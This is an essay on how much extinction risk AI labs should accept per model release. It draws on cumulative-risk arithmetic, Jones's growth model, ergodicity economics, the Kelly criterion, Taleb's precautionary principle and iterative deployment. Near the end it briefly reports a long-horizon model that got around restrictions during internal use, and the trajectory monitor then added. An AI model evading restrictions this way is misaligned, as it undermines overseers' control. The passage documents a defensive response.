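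The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warned against using a number such as 2% as the limit for each release. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After "a few dozen releases", he wrote, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At 2% per release, this happens at the 35th release, when the chance of survival falls from 50.3% to 49.3%. It makes no difference who releases the models, so five labs with seven releases each would together raise the chance of extinction above 50%, though each would have taken only a 13% risk by itself.

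Aaronson had offered his 2% as the price of the whole bargain. Spread evenly over 35 releases, it comes to about 0.06% each.

Häggström's formula holds even if the risks of successive releases are linked, as long as p means the risk of a release given that all the earlier ones went well. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists had not completely ruled out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It couldn't have, and once the test had shown this, another bomb of the same kind carried no such risk. If the danger of AI depended on a single fact like that one, a 2% risk at the first release would never add up to more than 2%. But a lab that learned from its first success would then find less than 2% risk in a similar second model, and a 2% limit would allow it to release something more dangerous instead. If it used its full allowance every time,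 its chance of causing ruin would still pass 50% at the 35th release.

A lab that wants to keep its total risk to 1% over 50 releases can allow each release the same risk of 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02%. Equal shares simplify the calculation, but it would make more sense to allot most of the risk to the releases that do the most good for the risk they carry. A lab would need about 15,000 releases without a catastrophe to confirm from its record alone, at the 95% standard, that it was meeting the 0.02% limit.

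### Do survived risks count against the budget?

After 25 of those 50 releases, with nothing gone wrong, the lab has taken roughly a 0.5% chance of ruin that it can no longer change. The remaining 25 carry another 0.5% if the lab keeps to its limits.

If a lab counted the first half of its risk budget as unused because nothing happened, the remaining releases could share the full 1%, and the limit for each would double to 0.04%. A lab that kept reasoning this way would have no limit on its total risk. If it allowed itself a fresh 1% for every release, its cumulative chance of ruin would pass 50% at the 69th.

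A lab could instead set itself a fixed lifetime risk budget, so that every risk it survives reduces how much it may risk later. This would produce the strong asymmetric rule directly. Suppose two labs are about to release identical models into identical worlds. One has already taken risks adding up to 0.9%, and the other has taken none. With a lifetime budget of 1%, the first may risk about 0.1% more, while the second may risk the full 1%. Yet both models would put the same people in the same danger and offer them the same benefits. The labs have different limits only because the budget includes past risks that no longer threaten anyone.

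It is better to think of the limits as a plan made in advance. When a lab decides how much risk to allow for its thirtieth release, it already knows that this release will happen only if the first 29 don't end in ruin. Getting that far is no reason to tighten or loosen the limit, unless the lab has learned something about the danger or about what is at stake.

A lifetime budget is still useful. Some risks from past releases remain, since a thief may still use stolen model weights, and a lab should keep counting those. A lab that doubts its own future judgement might also commit to a fixed total to keep itself from accepting more risk later.

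The lab also has to decide how many releases its risk limit covers. If it always allows a 1% risk of ruin over the next 50 releases, each release gets 0.02%, and the total reaches nearly 10% after 500. Any constant risk, however small, makes ruin certain if releases continue forever. The total stays under a fixed limit only if the risk per release shrinks fast enough. For example, if a lab allowed 0.5% for one release, 0.25% for the next, and kept halving, the total would never exceed 1%. This is a real argument for more caution over time, but it depends on how many releases are still to come.

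### Benefits and stakes

Suppose a release causes a catastrophe with probability p. Let b be its benefit if it goes well, compared with what the lab would otherwise do, and let V be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy. The release has positive expected value if (1 − p)b > pV, or equivalently if p < b/(b + V). If b is 1 and V is 1,000, p must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

This formula gives the best case for the strong asymmetric rule. If earlier releases have gone so well that the world now has twice as much to lose, V doubles to 2,000. If the next release still offers a benefit of 1, its limit halves to about 0.05%. But if its benefit also doubles, the limit is 2/2,002, the same 0.1% as before.

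Success therefore lowers the acceptable risk if and only if it raises V by a larger proportion than b. It may also have lowered the lab's estimate of p, which reduces the need for protection. Because b is much smaller than V, the highest acceptable risk is very nearly b/V, so the next release needs more protection than before if p × V/b has risen. A lab whose estimate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,030 after 30 clean releases should tighten its margins if V/b has risen by more than 3% over those releases. It would be tightening because it has more to lose, and that reason applies equally to a newcomer with the same estimate.

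A lab can easily overstate b. A lab considering a wider margin is usually choosing between releasing a model now and releasing it later or with stricter filters, so it should count only the value lost to the delay or the filters. Suppose a model is worth 1 over five years of use. Delaying it by six months loses about 0.1, so with V at 1,000, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points.

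### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) offers a way to test whether V outpaces b as the world gets richer. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by g = 10% a year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. A planner who cares about everybody's welfare chooses how many years, T, to run it. Consumption then reaches e^(gT) times its starting level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT).

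Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. One more year of AI brings growth worth 10% of consumption but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner should therefore continue until δ times the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of yearly consumption, reaches 10%. If δ is 1%, that happens when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If δ is 2%, the planner should never start, because the limit is five times yearly consumption and a year of life is already worth about six.

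How much richer people must get before the value of life rises from six to ten depends on the *curvature of utility*, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure it with a coefficient, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of life rises slowly. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. When γ is 2, there is a limit to the wellbeing that consumption can bring, and on Jones's numbers the average American already has six-sevenths of it. The planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the risk is 2%.

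This gives the strong rule some economic support. In Jones's model, the highest yearly risk worth taking today is 10% divided by six, or 1.7%. If AI doubled everyone's consumption, that limit would fall to 1.5% with a γ of 1 and to 0.8% with a γ of 2. The limit falls because, as a society gets richer, the value of life rises by a larger proportion than the dollar value of growth.

In a second version, the whole risk of extinction comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The AI raises growth from 2% a year to 10% or, in an extreme case, makes consumption infinite. The table gives the highest risk that the planner would accept.

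| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. Longer lives justify a lot, because their benefit isn't subject to the limit on how much people can gain from consumption. In this model, halving the death rate raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. All these limits apply to the total risk from AI, so a lab can't accept the same risk again at each release. If it accepted a 4.9% risk every time, the cumulative chance of ruin would pass 50% at the fourteenth release.

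Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, and their limits would be lower. His model leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds that possibility, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is optimal for some parameter values.

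Similar assumptions can give much lower limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a world without transformative AI to one in which it brings 30% growth and a risk of immediate extinction. With a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner in its model accepts a risk of at most 0.28% (the paper's text misprints this as 0.0028%). With a γ of 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000. Jones's formula, with his own inputs, gives about 10% for a γ of 1.5, mostly because the two models value life differently. At that γ, Growiec and Prettner's results imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 times yearly consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Jones's figure has better support, because it comes from estimates of what people give up to avoid small risks of death. But it reflects how people value their own lives, and they may well want more caution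 about human extinction.

### Would faster progress be safer?

In Jones's model, humanity faces no risk of extinction if it does without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that already contains dangerous technology. They plot the yearly risk of catastrophe over time and call the area under the curve the cumulative risk, X. Humanity survives with probability e^(−X). If progress stops at a stage where the yearly risk is above zero, X grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Moving through that stage faster reduces X.

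Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a richer society will give up more consumption for safety. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk under the best policy rises for a time and then falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of long-term survival. In their illustrative simulation, the risk today is 0.1% a year and that chance is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they conclude more generally that the risk-minimizing growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

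The case for speed works best for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as those from nuclear arsenals. Other dangers come from taking a new step. For a fixed series of steps with fixed risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that going faster leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping avoids the risk of the remaining steps. A model release mostly poses this second kind of danger, and a wider safety margin lowers the risk of each release. Their paper is therefore a good argument against halting progress forever but a weak one against stronger safeguards on the next model. They also assume that safety policy responds to wealth. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that fear of rivals can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are.

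### The cost of delay

Aaronson defended his 2% on similar grounds in a follow-up essay, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. Even before AI, he would have put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, which happens to match the separate figure for the risk he would accept. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity. On these estimates AI doesn't make survival less likely overall, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". In the earlier essay he had pointed to the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who he thinks did great harm in the name of safety by forcing the world to burn more fossil fuel.

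The argument fits into the formula if we count protection from other dangers as part of b. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of ruin each year and a new model would cut it by a tenth, ten years of use would remove about 0.1 percentage points of risk. It would then make sense to accept up to that much risk from the release. But a six-month delay would give up only 0.005 percentage points of that protection, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the release's own risk by more than that.

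Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it then raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

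Those figures compare launching at once with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the AI safer. In his basic model everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so unless the risk is very high, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points or more. A risk of 1% is hardly ever worth waiting to reduce. Higher risks can justify a delay, usually of less than ten years. In many of his scenarios it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn fastest when they can study the real system.

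Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could push the work into military programmes or to less careful countries, or let computing power pile up so that progress leaps ahead when the pause ends. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. He adds that people who call for a pause lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

Anyone who wants wider margins should count the people who would die because of the delay. But Bostrom's basic model overstates how many lives a short wait would lose. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population, not the 2.5% in his model. Only an AI that cured nearly everything at once would save them all. If the next model would prevent one death in a thousand, delaying it six months would lose about 31,000 lives, the same expected toll as a 4 in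 a million chance of killing everyone. If waiting cut the risk of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, it would save an expected 400,000 people, even without counting future generations.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people alive today. In a foreword to the forum version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that an all-things-considered answer would have to include other factors. He told a commenter that counting only present people's interests could be a component of a more plausible view. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chose to publish first, and that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives.

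V is far larger if we include future people. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if we count only people alive now. With Bostrom's earlier estimate of 10^16 future people on Earth, the figure is 10 billion. Häggström doesn't base his argument on either number, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

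### Who bears the ruin?

A company that counts only its own losses will accept far more risk than the public should, because its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a release would earn the company 1 and bring everyone else benefits of 9, while in a catastrophe the company would lose 1,000 and everyone else would lose a million. The company's limit is about 0.1%. If we count everybody, b is 10, V is just over a million and the limit is about 0.001%, so a company that kept to its own limit could be taking a hundred times too much risk.

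In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues that companies invest too little in AI safety because they profit from capability, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Leigh also cites later work in which Jones finds that spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk can be justified without giving any weight to future generations. In Jones's main calculation, the justified spending is above 8% of GDP a year.

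A lab's leaders may not be careful enough even though extinction would kill them too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger gambles than humanity as a whole. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and chief executives whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for this kind of risk.

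The case for the strong asymmetric rule also depends on who bears the ruin. A few successful releases can double what a lab is worth, which gives it a selfish reason to be more careful than a start-up with little to lose. Those releases can't have doubled the value of humanity's future, which was already vast before them. For humanity, V/b rises mainly through the effect of wealth that Jones describes, or if AI has made a long future more likely. If the chance of such a future went from 50% to 60%, V would rise by about a fifth. The rule therefore has its largest effect on a company's private limit, which was much too loose to begin with.

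Even a correct calculation of the risk doesn't settle whether a lab may impose it on people who haven't agreed to it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, but those passengers can at least say no. Häggström accepts that giving everyone on Earth a veto would block almost any large project, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

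## Does the ergodicity critique of expected value call for more caution?

A lab that decides by expected value weighs a release's benefits against the harm of ruin, each multiplied by its probability. The physicist Ole Peters argues in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics* (2019) that this is the wrong average for anyone who faces gambles one after another. His approach, *ergodicity economics*, appeals to people who worry about existential risk because it seems to explain what is wrong with repeatedly taking risks that look favourable. If he is right, a lab could estimate every probability correctly and still take too much risk.

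### Averages over players and averages over time

An *ensemble average* is the average over many players at one moment, and for a very large group it equals the expected value. A *time average* is one player's average result per round over many rounds. A quantity is *ergodic* if the two averages are the same. The share of heads in coin tosses is ergodic, because a thousand people tossing once each and one person tossing a thousand times will both get about half heads.

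Peters's best-known example is a gamble in which wealth is not ergodic. Each round, a player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average over players is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A long run contains about as many heads as tails, so a single player's wealth is multiplied by about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

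After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 131 times the original stake, but the median player has only about 0.5% of their stake left. About 86% of players have lost money, and about 1 in 60,000 players hold more than half of all the wealth. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) explains that the result of any finite run depends on luck, but as the game goes on, the probability that a player's average loss is close to 5% a round approaches 1.

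This gap appears when each result multiplies what the player already has, not merely because the bet is repeated. If heads instead paid a fixed $50 and tails cost a fixed $40, a typical player with enough money to keep going would gain about $5 a round, the same as the average. Peters recommends maximising whichever growth rate fits the way wealth changes. For fixed dollar stakes, that means maximising expected value, and he advises more caution only when gains and losses compound.

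### The Kelly criterion

The player doesn't have to choose between staking everything and refusing to play. Suppose they stake a fraction f of their wealth each time. Heads then multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.5f, and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the two factors:

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

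The long-run growth rate peaks where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), so f = 0.25. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth gains 12.5% or loses 10% on each toss, and their wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. After 100 rounds, the median player has 1.86 times their starting wealth. Staking half produces no growth, and staking more than half makes wealth shrink.

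This is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. Peters credits him and says his own "modest contribution" is to frame such results as a question of ergodicity.

The formula for f contains the odds and the payoffs but not the player's wealth or history. A player should stake a quarter of their wealth whether they have just won ten times or lost ten times. If we treat an AI lab as such a player, a clean record gives it no reason to tighten or loosen its safety margins. It should keep risking the same proportion of what it has.

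Past results do matter to a player who is unsure about the coin. If heads has probability q, the best stake is 4.5q − 2, so a small change in the player's estimate of q changes the stake a lot. Someone who thinks heads has a 60% chance should stake 70% of their wealth, but if the coin is actually fair, they will lose about 1.4% a round in the long run. Many gamblers stake only half of what Kelly's formula recommends, to allow for such errors. With the fair coin, half the recommended stake still gives about three-quarters of the maximum growth rate. A better estimate of the odds would justify reducing this safety margin, but thirty releases without a catastrophe improve a lab's estimate of a small risk very little.

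The Kelly criterion isn't always cautious either. Under the standard version of the formula, an investor who expects shares to return 5 percentage points a year more than safe savings, with a yearly volatility of 16%, should borrow enough to hold almost twice their wealth in shares, which most people would find frightening.

### Did economists overlook time?

Economists have long had an explanation for refusing the coin toss. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people care about the usefulness, or *utility*, of money, and that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. *Expected utility* is the average of that usefulness, weighted by probability. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the calculation is the same as Kelly's, and the player refuses because staking everything on the coin lowers expected utility.

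Peters accepts that the equations match but objects to the reasoning behind them. He argues that an expected value describes a group that pools its results, and a lone decision-maker can't collect winnings from copies of themselves in parallel universes. He therefore thinks economists made an error about time and covered it up with psychology.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, reply that expected utility needs neither ergodicity nor parallel universes. It ranks sets of possible outcomes by their probability and usefulness, and it applies equally to a choice one person makes once. The average can be a sensible guide even if nobody receives it. When deciding under uncertainty, people routinely imagine outcomes that never happen.

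Expected utility can also handle repeated bets. Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, points out that any finite series of bets can be rewritten as a single bet. Two rounds of the coin toss amount to a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. Someone who dislikes those combined odds can refuse the whole series.

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification". *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) also treats it as advice to maximise growth. The economist Paul Samuelson had argued for years against making that a rule for everybody. Over 100 rounds of the coin toss, a player who stakes a quarter of their money each round has about a 96% chance of finishing ahead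 of one who stakes everything. But on average, the first player ends with about 3.5 times their starting money and the second with 131 times. Someone who cared only about average dollars would make no logical mistake by staking everything. Samuelson also showed that always choosing the option more likely to come out ahead can produce circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

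Peters's first answer is that his theory explains where the utility curve comes from. His group's website, the London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*, presents the theory as an interpretation of expected utility in which the logarithm follows from how wealth grows rather than from a person's tastes.

Peters also answers with an experiment, led by the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme in Copenhagen. Hulme's group gave 18 people about $150 and had each make 312 choices between gambles with fixed dollar stakes, then did the same with gambles that multiplied their wealth. If utility is a fixed personal trait, the kind of gamble shouldn't change how cautious a person is. Peters reports that every participant became more cautious when the gambles were multiplicative, as his theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues doubt that his theory explains the result. Each payout depended on only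 ten of the 312 choices, picked at random, and the experimenters kept payouts below about $560. Multiplicative gambles are also harder to work out in your head, which can make people more cautious whatever their utility curve.

Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters, argue in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) that Ford and Kay misunderstood the theory, that it makes predictions of its own, and that laboratory results support them. Ford and Kay conclude in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that their criticism "remains unanswered".

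The economists make the stronger argument about what expected utility assumes. Whether Peters describes real gamblers better matters little for an AI lab's safety margins. His coin toss still shows the danger of judging a repeated gamble by its average payoff in dollars. A lab could avoid this by using a curved utility function, as Jones does in his model of growth and extinction.

### When the loss is total

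In the coin toss, a player always has something left. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a gamble has any chance of leaving a player with nothing, the average logarithm of the player's wealth is also minus infinity. A player who follows Kelly's formula avoids this by keeping part of their wealth out of the bet. A lab can lower the risk by limiting who uses a model, but it can't keep three-quarters of humanity out of a catastrophe's reach.

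If extinction counts as zero, the rule gives every release that could cause it the worst possible score, whether the risk is 10% or 1 in a billion. Cancelling the release scores no better, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could still end humanity. So the lab can't use the rule to decide whether to release, wait or add a safeguard.

A thought experiment from Doctor and colleagues shows that choosing the option with the highest average growth rate can go badly wrong even when wealth never reaches zero. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. In process A, every round is certain to divide their wealth by 1,000, which leaves them with a thousandth of a cent. In process B, every round multiplies their wealth by ten with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. More than 99.9% of the time, process B leaves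 them with $10 million, and nearly everyone would choose it. But process A has the higher average growth rate, because using logarithms gives so much weight to the tiny chance of near-total loss. The growth rate would be a better guide over thousands of rounds, when that loss would become likely, than it is over three.

One could repair the rule by giving extinction a very small value instead of zero. Suppose a release would make the world 10% richer if it went well. If we treat extinction as cutting the world's wealth to a millionth of its present level, the average logarithm of wealth rises as long as the risk is below about 0.7%. If we treat it as a cut to a trillionth, the limit is about 0.3%. The limit therefore depends on the value we give extinction, which ergodicity economics doesn't determine, and both limits are far higher than most people who worry about extinction would accept.

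The Kelly criterion is extremely cautious about ruin because it counts ruin as zero wealth, not because the logarithm is especially cautious in itself. Jones also used the logarithm, in a model that gave being alive a finite value, and his planner accepted a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. The London Mathematical Laboratory lists absorbing states, which a process can never leave, among its current research subjects.

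### Taleb's argument that ruin defeats cost-benefit analysis

Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare events, takes a more radical position. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that nobody should use cost-benefit analysis for an action that could ruin society as a whole. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time that it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever is an infinite harm. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

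One argument for caution is that people should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable", because even a tiny risk ends in ruin if they keep taking it. Anyone who wants to take an action that carries such a risk must therefore show that it is almost certainly safe.

The principle applies only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through the whole system. Taleb and colleagues exempt small-scale nuclear power because accident damage would be local and engineers have studied it well. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control. They would presumably judge an AI model by how far its harm could spread. A model that a few organisations use through a closely monitored service is more like the nuclear plant, while one whose weights anyone can download is more like the crops.

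Treating ruin as infinitely bad has the same problem as the logarithm of zero, because it makes a 1-in-a-billion risk as bad as a 10% one. Ford objects that making ruin a special case "risks proving too much". We would have to drop everything else to prevent asteroid strikes, or admit that we can't make decisions in a world where one might happen. He also asks what counts as ruin. A gambler with an edge who brings limited cash to a casino must stop when it runs out, but it would be odd if ordinary analysis worked only when the casino accepted credit cards.

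Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by treating some risks as having practically zero probability. The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so people needn't worry that an ordinary small action will end life. That is sensible, but it means the size of a probability still matters. A lab that puts its risk at 1 in a billion will call it practically zero, and a critic who puts it at 1 in 100 will call it genuine, so they will still be arguing about the estimate.

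The infinite-harm argument faces a further difficulty if AI could also prevent ruin. If losing humanity's future is infinitely bad, anything that makes this loss less likely is infinitely good, and we can't subtract one infinity from the other. Scott Aaronson and Nick Bostrom both argue that AI might save people from other dangers. Taleb and colleagues dismiss a similar argument about crops and famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They expect new interventions to have unforeseen effects, and would rather remove the source of a threat than add another technology to fight it. This is a good reason to distrust a lab that treats its model's protective benefits as certain. But it relies on a judgement about how often interventions backfire, and the infinite-harm argument was supposed to make such probabilities irrelevant.

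Repeated exposure to a small risk doesn't by itself show that labs should be more cautious. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per exposure, it takes about 6,900 exposures for ruin to become more likely than not, and a lab can lower the risk or stop long before that.

Taleb has a better case where he questions the averages themselves. In a *fat-tailed* distribution, a single event can outweigh all the others. Taleb and colleagues contrast body weight with wealth: no adult weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) says that traditional cost-benefit analysis fails where statistical averages are unreliable. Suppose a release has a 0.02% chance of killing all eight billion people. Its expected toll is 1.6 million deaths, but a lab that averaged the damage from its last 30 releases would almost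 certainly find no sign of this risk. This is a strong reason not to estimate the danger from past losses. It doesn't rule out expected value, because the 1.6 million is itself an expected value, calculated from an explicit estimate of the rare event.

Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody would call a giant game of Russian roulette safe because the last player survived, and that a change to a whole system needs a very long history before the absence of harm "carries any weight". This argument supports the weak asymmetric rule, under which a quiet period doesn't loosen margins, but not the strong rule, because they would demand near-certainty of safety from a lab's first dangerous release as much as from its thirtieth.

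### How expected value counts lost futures

Expected value, if calculated correctly, accounts for the way ruin cuts off everything that would have come later. Suppose a lab plans 50 releases, each with a benefit of 1 and a 2% chance of ruin. If it looks at each release separately, it will expect 50 × 0.98 = 49 successes. But the tenth release can take place only if the first nine didn't end in ruin, so the chance that it happens and succeeds is 0.98^10, or 82%. For the fiftieth, the chance is 36%. Adding up all 50 chances gives about 31 expected successes, 18 fewer than the first calculation, which ignored the chance that ruin would prevent later releases.

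If ruin also wipes out the benefits of earlier releases, the plan is worth even less. The lab keeps anything only if all 50 releases go well, so the expected total is 50 × 0.364, or about 18.

In this version, a lab that maximizes expected value should become more careful as it succeeds, because it has more to lose while the benefit of the next release stays at 1. The highest risk worth taking is 10% after nine successes and 2% after 49. Kelly's formula keeps the stake at a constant fraction of the player's wealth because gains and losses both grow with that wealth. The limit falls so fast only because the example assumes there is nothing to lose except the lab's past gains.

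An expected value calculation can still favor extreme risks when it includes the futures that a catastrophe would destroy. The economist Tyler Cowen once asked the philosopher William MacAskill about a repeatable gamble with a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. Over 200 rounds, the chance of survival is less than 1 in a billion. But a surviving world's happiness would have doubled 200 times, so the expected value is about 10^51 times the starting happiness, even with the lost futures included.

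In a 2024 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, participants discussed whether ergodicity gives a reason to refuse Cowen's gamble. One participant simulated the gamble in 500 worlds, and the last of them ended in round 59. He proposed using expected value for single choices and for gains that add up, and ergodicity for repeated gambles that multiply what is at stake. People who care about future generations could then refuse the gamble without claiming that each additional life is worth less than the one before.

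Other participants thought he had argued only against *risk neutrality*, the view that twice as much happiness is always exactly twice as good. Someone who sincerely held that view should accept the gamble despite the risk of ruin, so anyone who refuses it doesn't hold the view. Ford added that the proposal doesn't determine which method to use, because a person can describe 200 repeated gambles as one choice with a 1-in-a-billion chance of survival.

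The critics seem right that the real disagreement is about values, but mild risk aversion isn't enough to solve the problem. One of them suggested measuring utility as the square root of happiness. By that measure, a 51% chance of doubling happiness isn't worth taking, since 0.51 × √2 is about 0.72, less than the 1 the world already has. But Cowen's 90% chance is worth taking, since 0.9 × √2 is about 1.27, and it stays worth taking each time it is offered, so the world almost certainly ends eventually. Putting an upper limit on how good things can get is a more reliable way to rule out such gambles. Jones's model has such a limit when the curvature of utility is 2. Doubling consumption then adds only about 8% to wellbeing, too little to justify a 10% risk of extinction, and a further doubling would add even less.

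Real releases also offer a much smaller gain than Cowen's gamble, since nobody expects each new model to double everything of value in the world. If a lab calculates expected value over the whole sequence of releases and counts everything at stake, it will usually find that it should accept only a very low risk, even without the ergodicity critique.

### Why many labs don't average out the danger

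Peters accepts that the average over a group matters if its members share their results. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), he gives the example of lottery players who agree to divide their winnings. Sharing also changes the outcome of his coin toss, in which a player alone loses about 5% a round in the long run. If three players each toss their own coin, then pool their money and divide it equally after every round, each one's wealth grows by about 1.6% a round, because one player's good luck makes up for another's bad luck before losses can compound.

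This works only if the tosses are independent and each player can lose only their own money. Some losses from AI meet these conditions. If a cyberattack through one lab's model costs that lab's customers a few million dollars, an insurer can pay them from the premiums of labs that had a better year. The average loss across labs is then useful, because it is close to what the insurer collects and pays out per lab.

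Extinction works the other way, because every lab puts the same world at risk. Suppose ten labs each take an independent 1% risk of causing it. If each lab had its own planet, an average of 9.9 of the ten planets would survive. On one shared planet, anyone survives only if none of the labs fails, and the probability of that is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. Everyone therefore faces a 9.6% risk, including the customers and staff of labs that may have done nothing wrong, and no survivors would remain to share anything with the victims.

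## When does a clean record justify a smaller margin?

A safety margin has drawbacks at every release, and it can also keep a lab from learning which of its fears were justified if strict filters and slow roll-outs stop people from using a model freely. The best argument for loosening is that a lab learns things from real use that it can't learn from tests, and that a lab which finds its fears exaggerated should remove the protections against them.

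### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has built its approach to safety around a version of this argument, which it calls *iterative deployment*. The company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as people, to arrive in a sudden leap. A lab that expects a leap can prepare only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks that a lab makes the next one safe by learning from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

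Experience gives the argument some support. After two years of offering GPT-3 and other models to outside developers, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". If that is typical, a lab that sets its filters before anyone has used the model will aim some of them at the wrong kinds of misuse, and could remove those filters without losing any safety.

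A better example comes from July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this work.

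This is good evidence for releasing in small steps but weaker evidence for loosening after a quiet period. OpenAI learned from things that went wrong, and those problems were tolerable because few people had access and the company was monitoring them. If nothing had gone wrong, it would have learned much less. Even the 2025 statement describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

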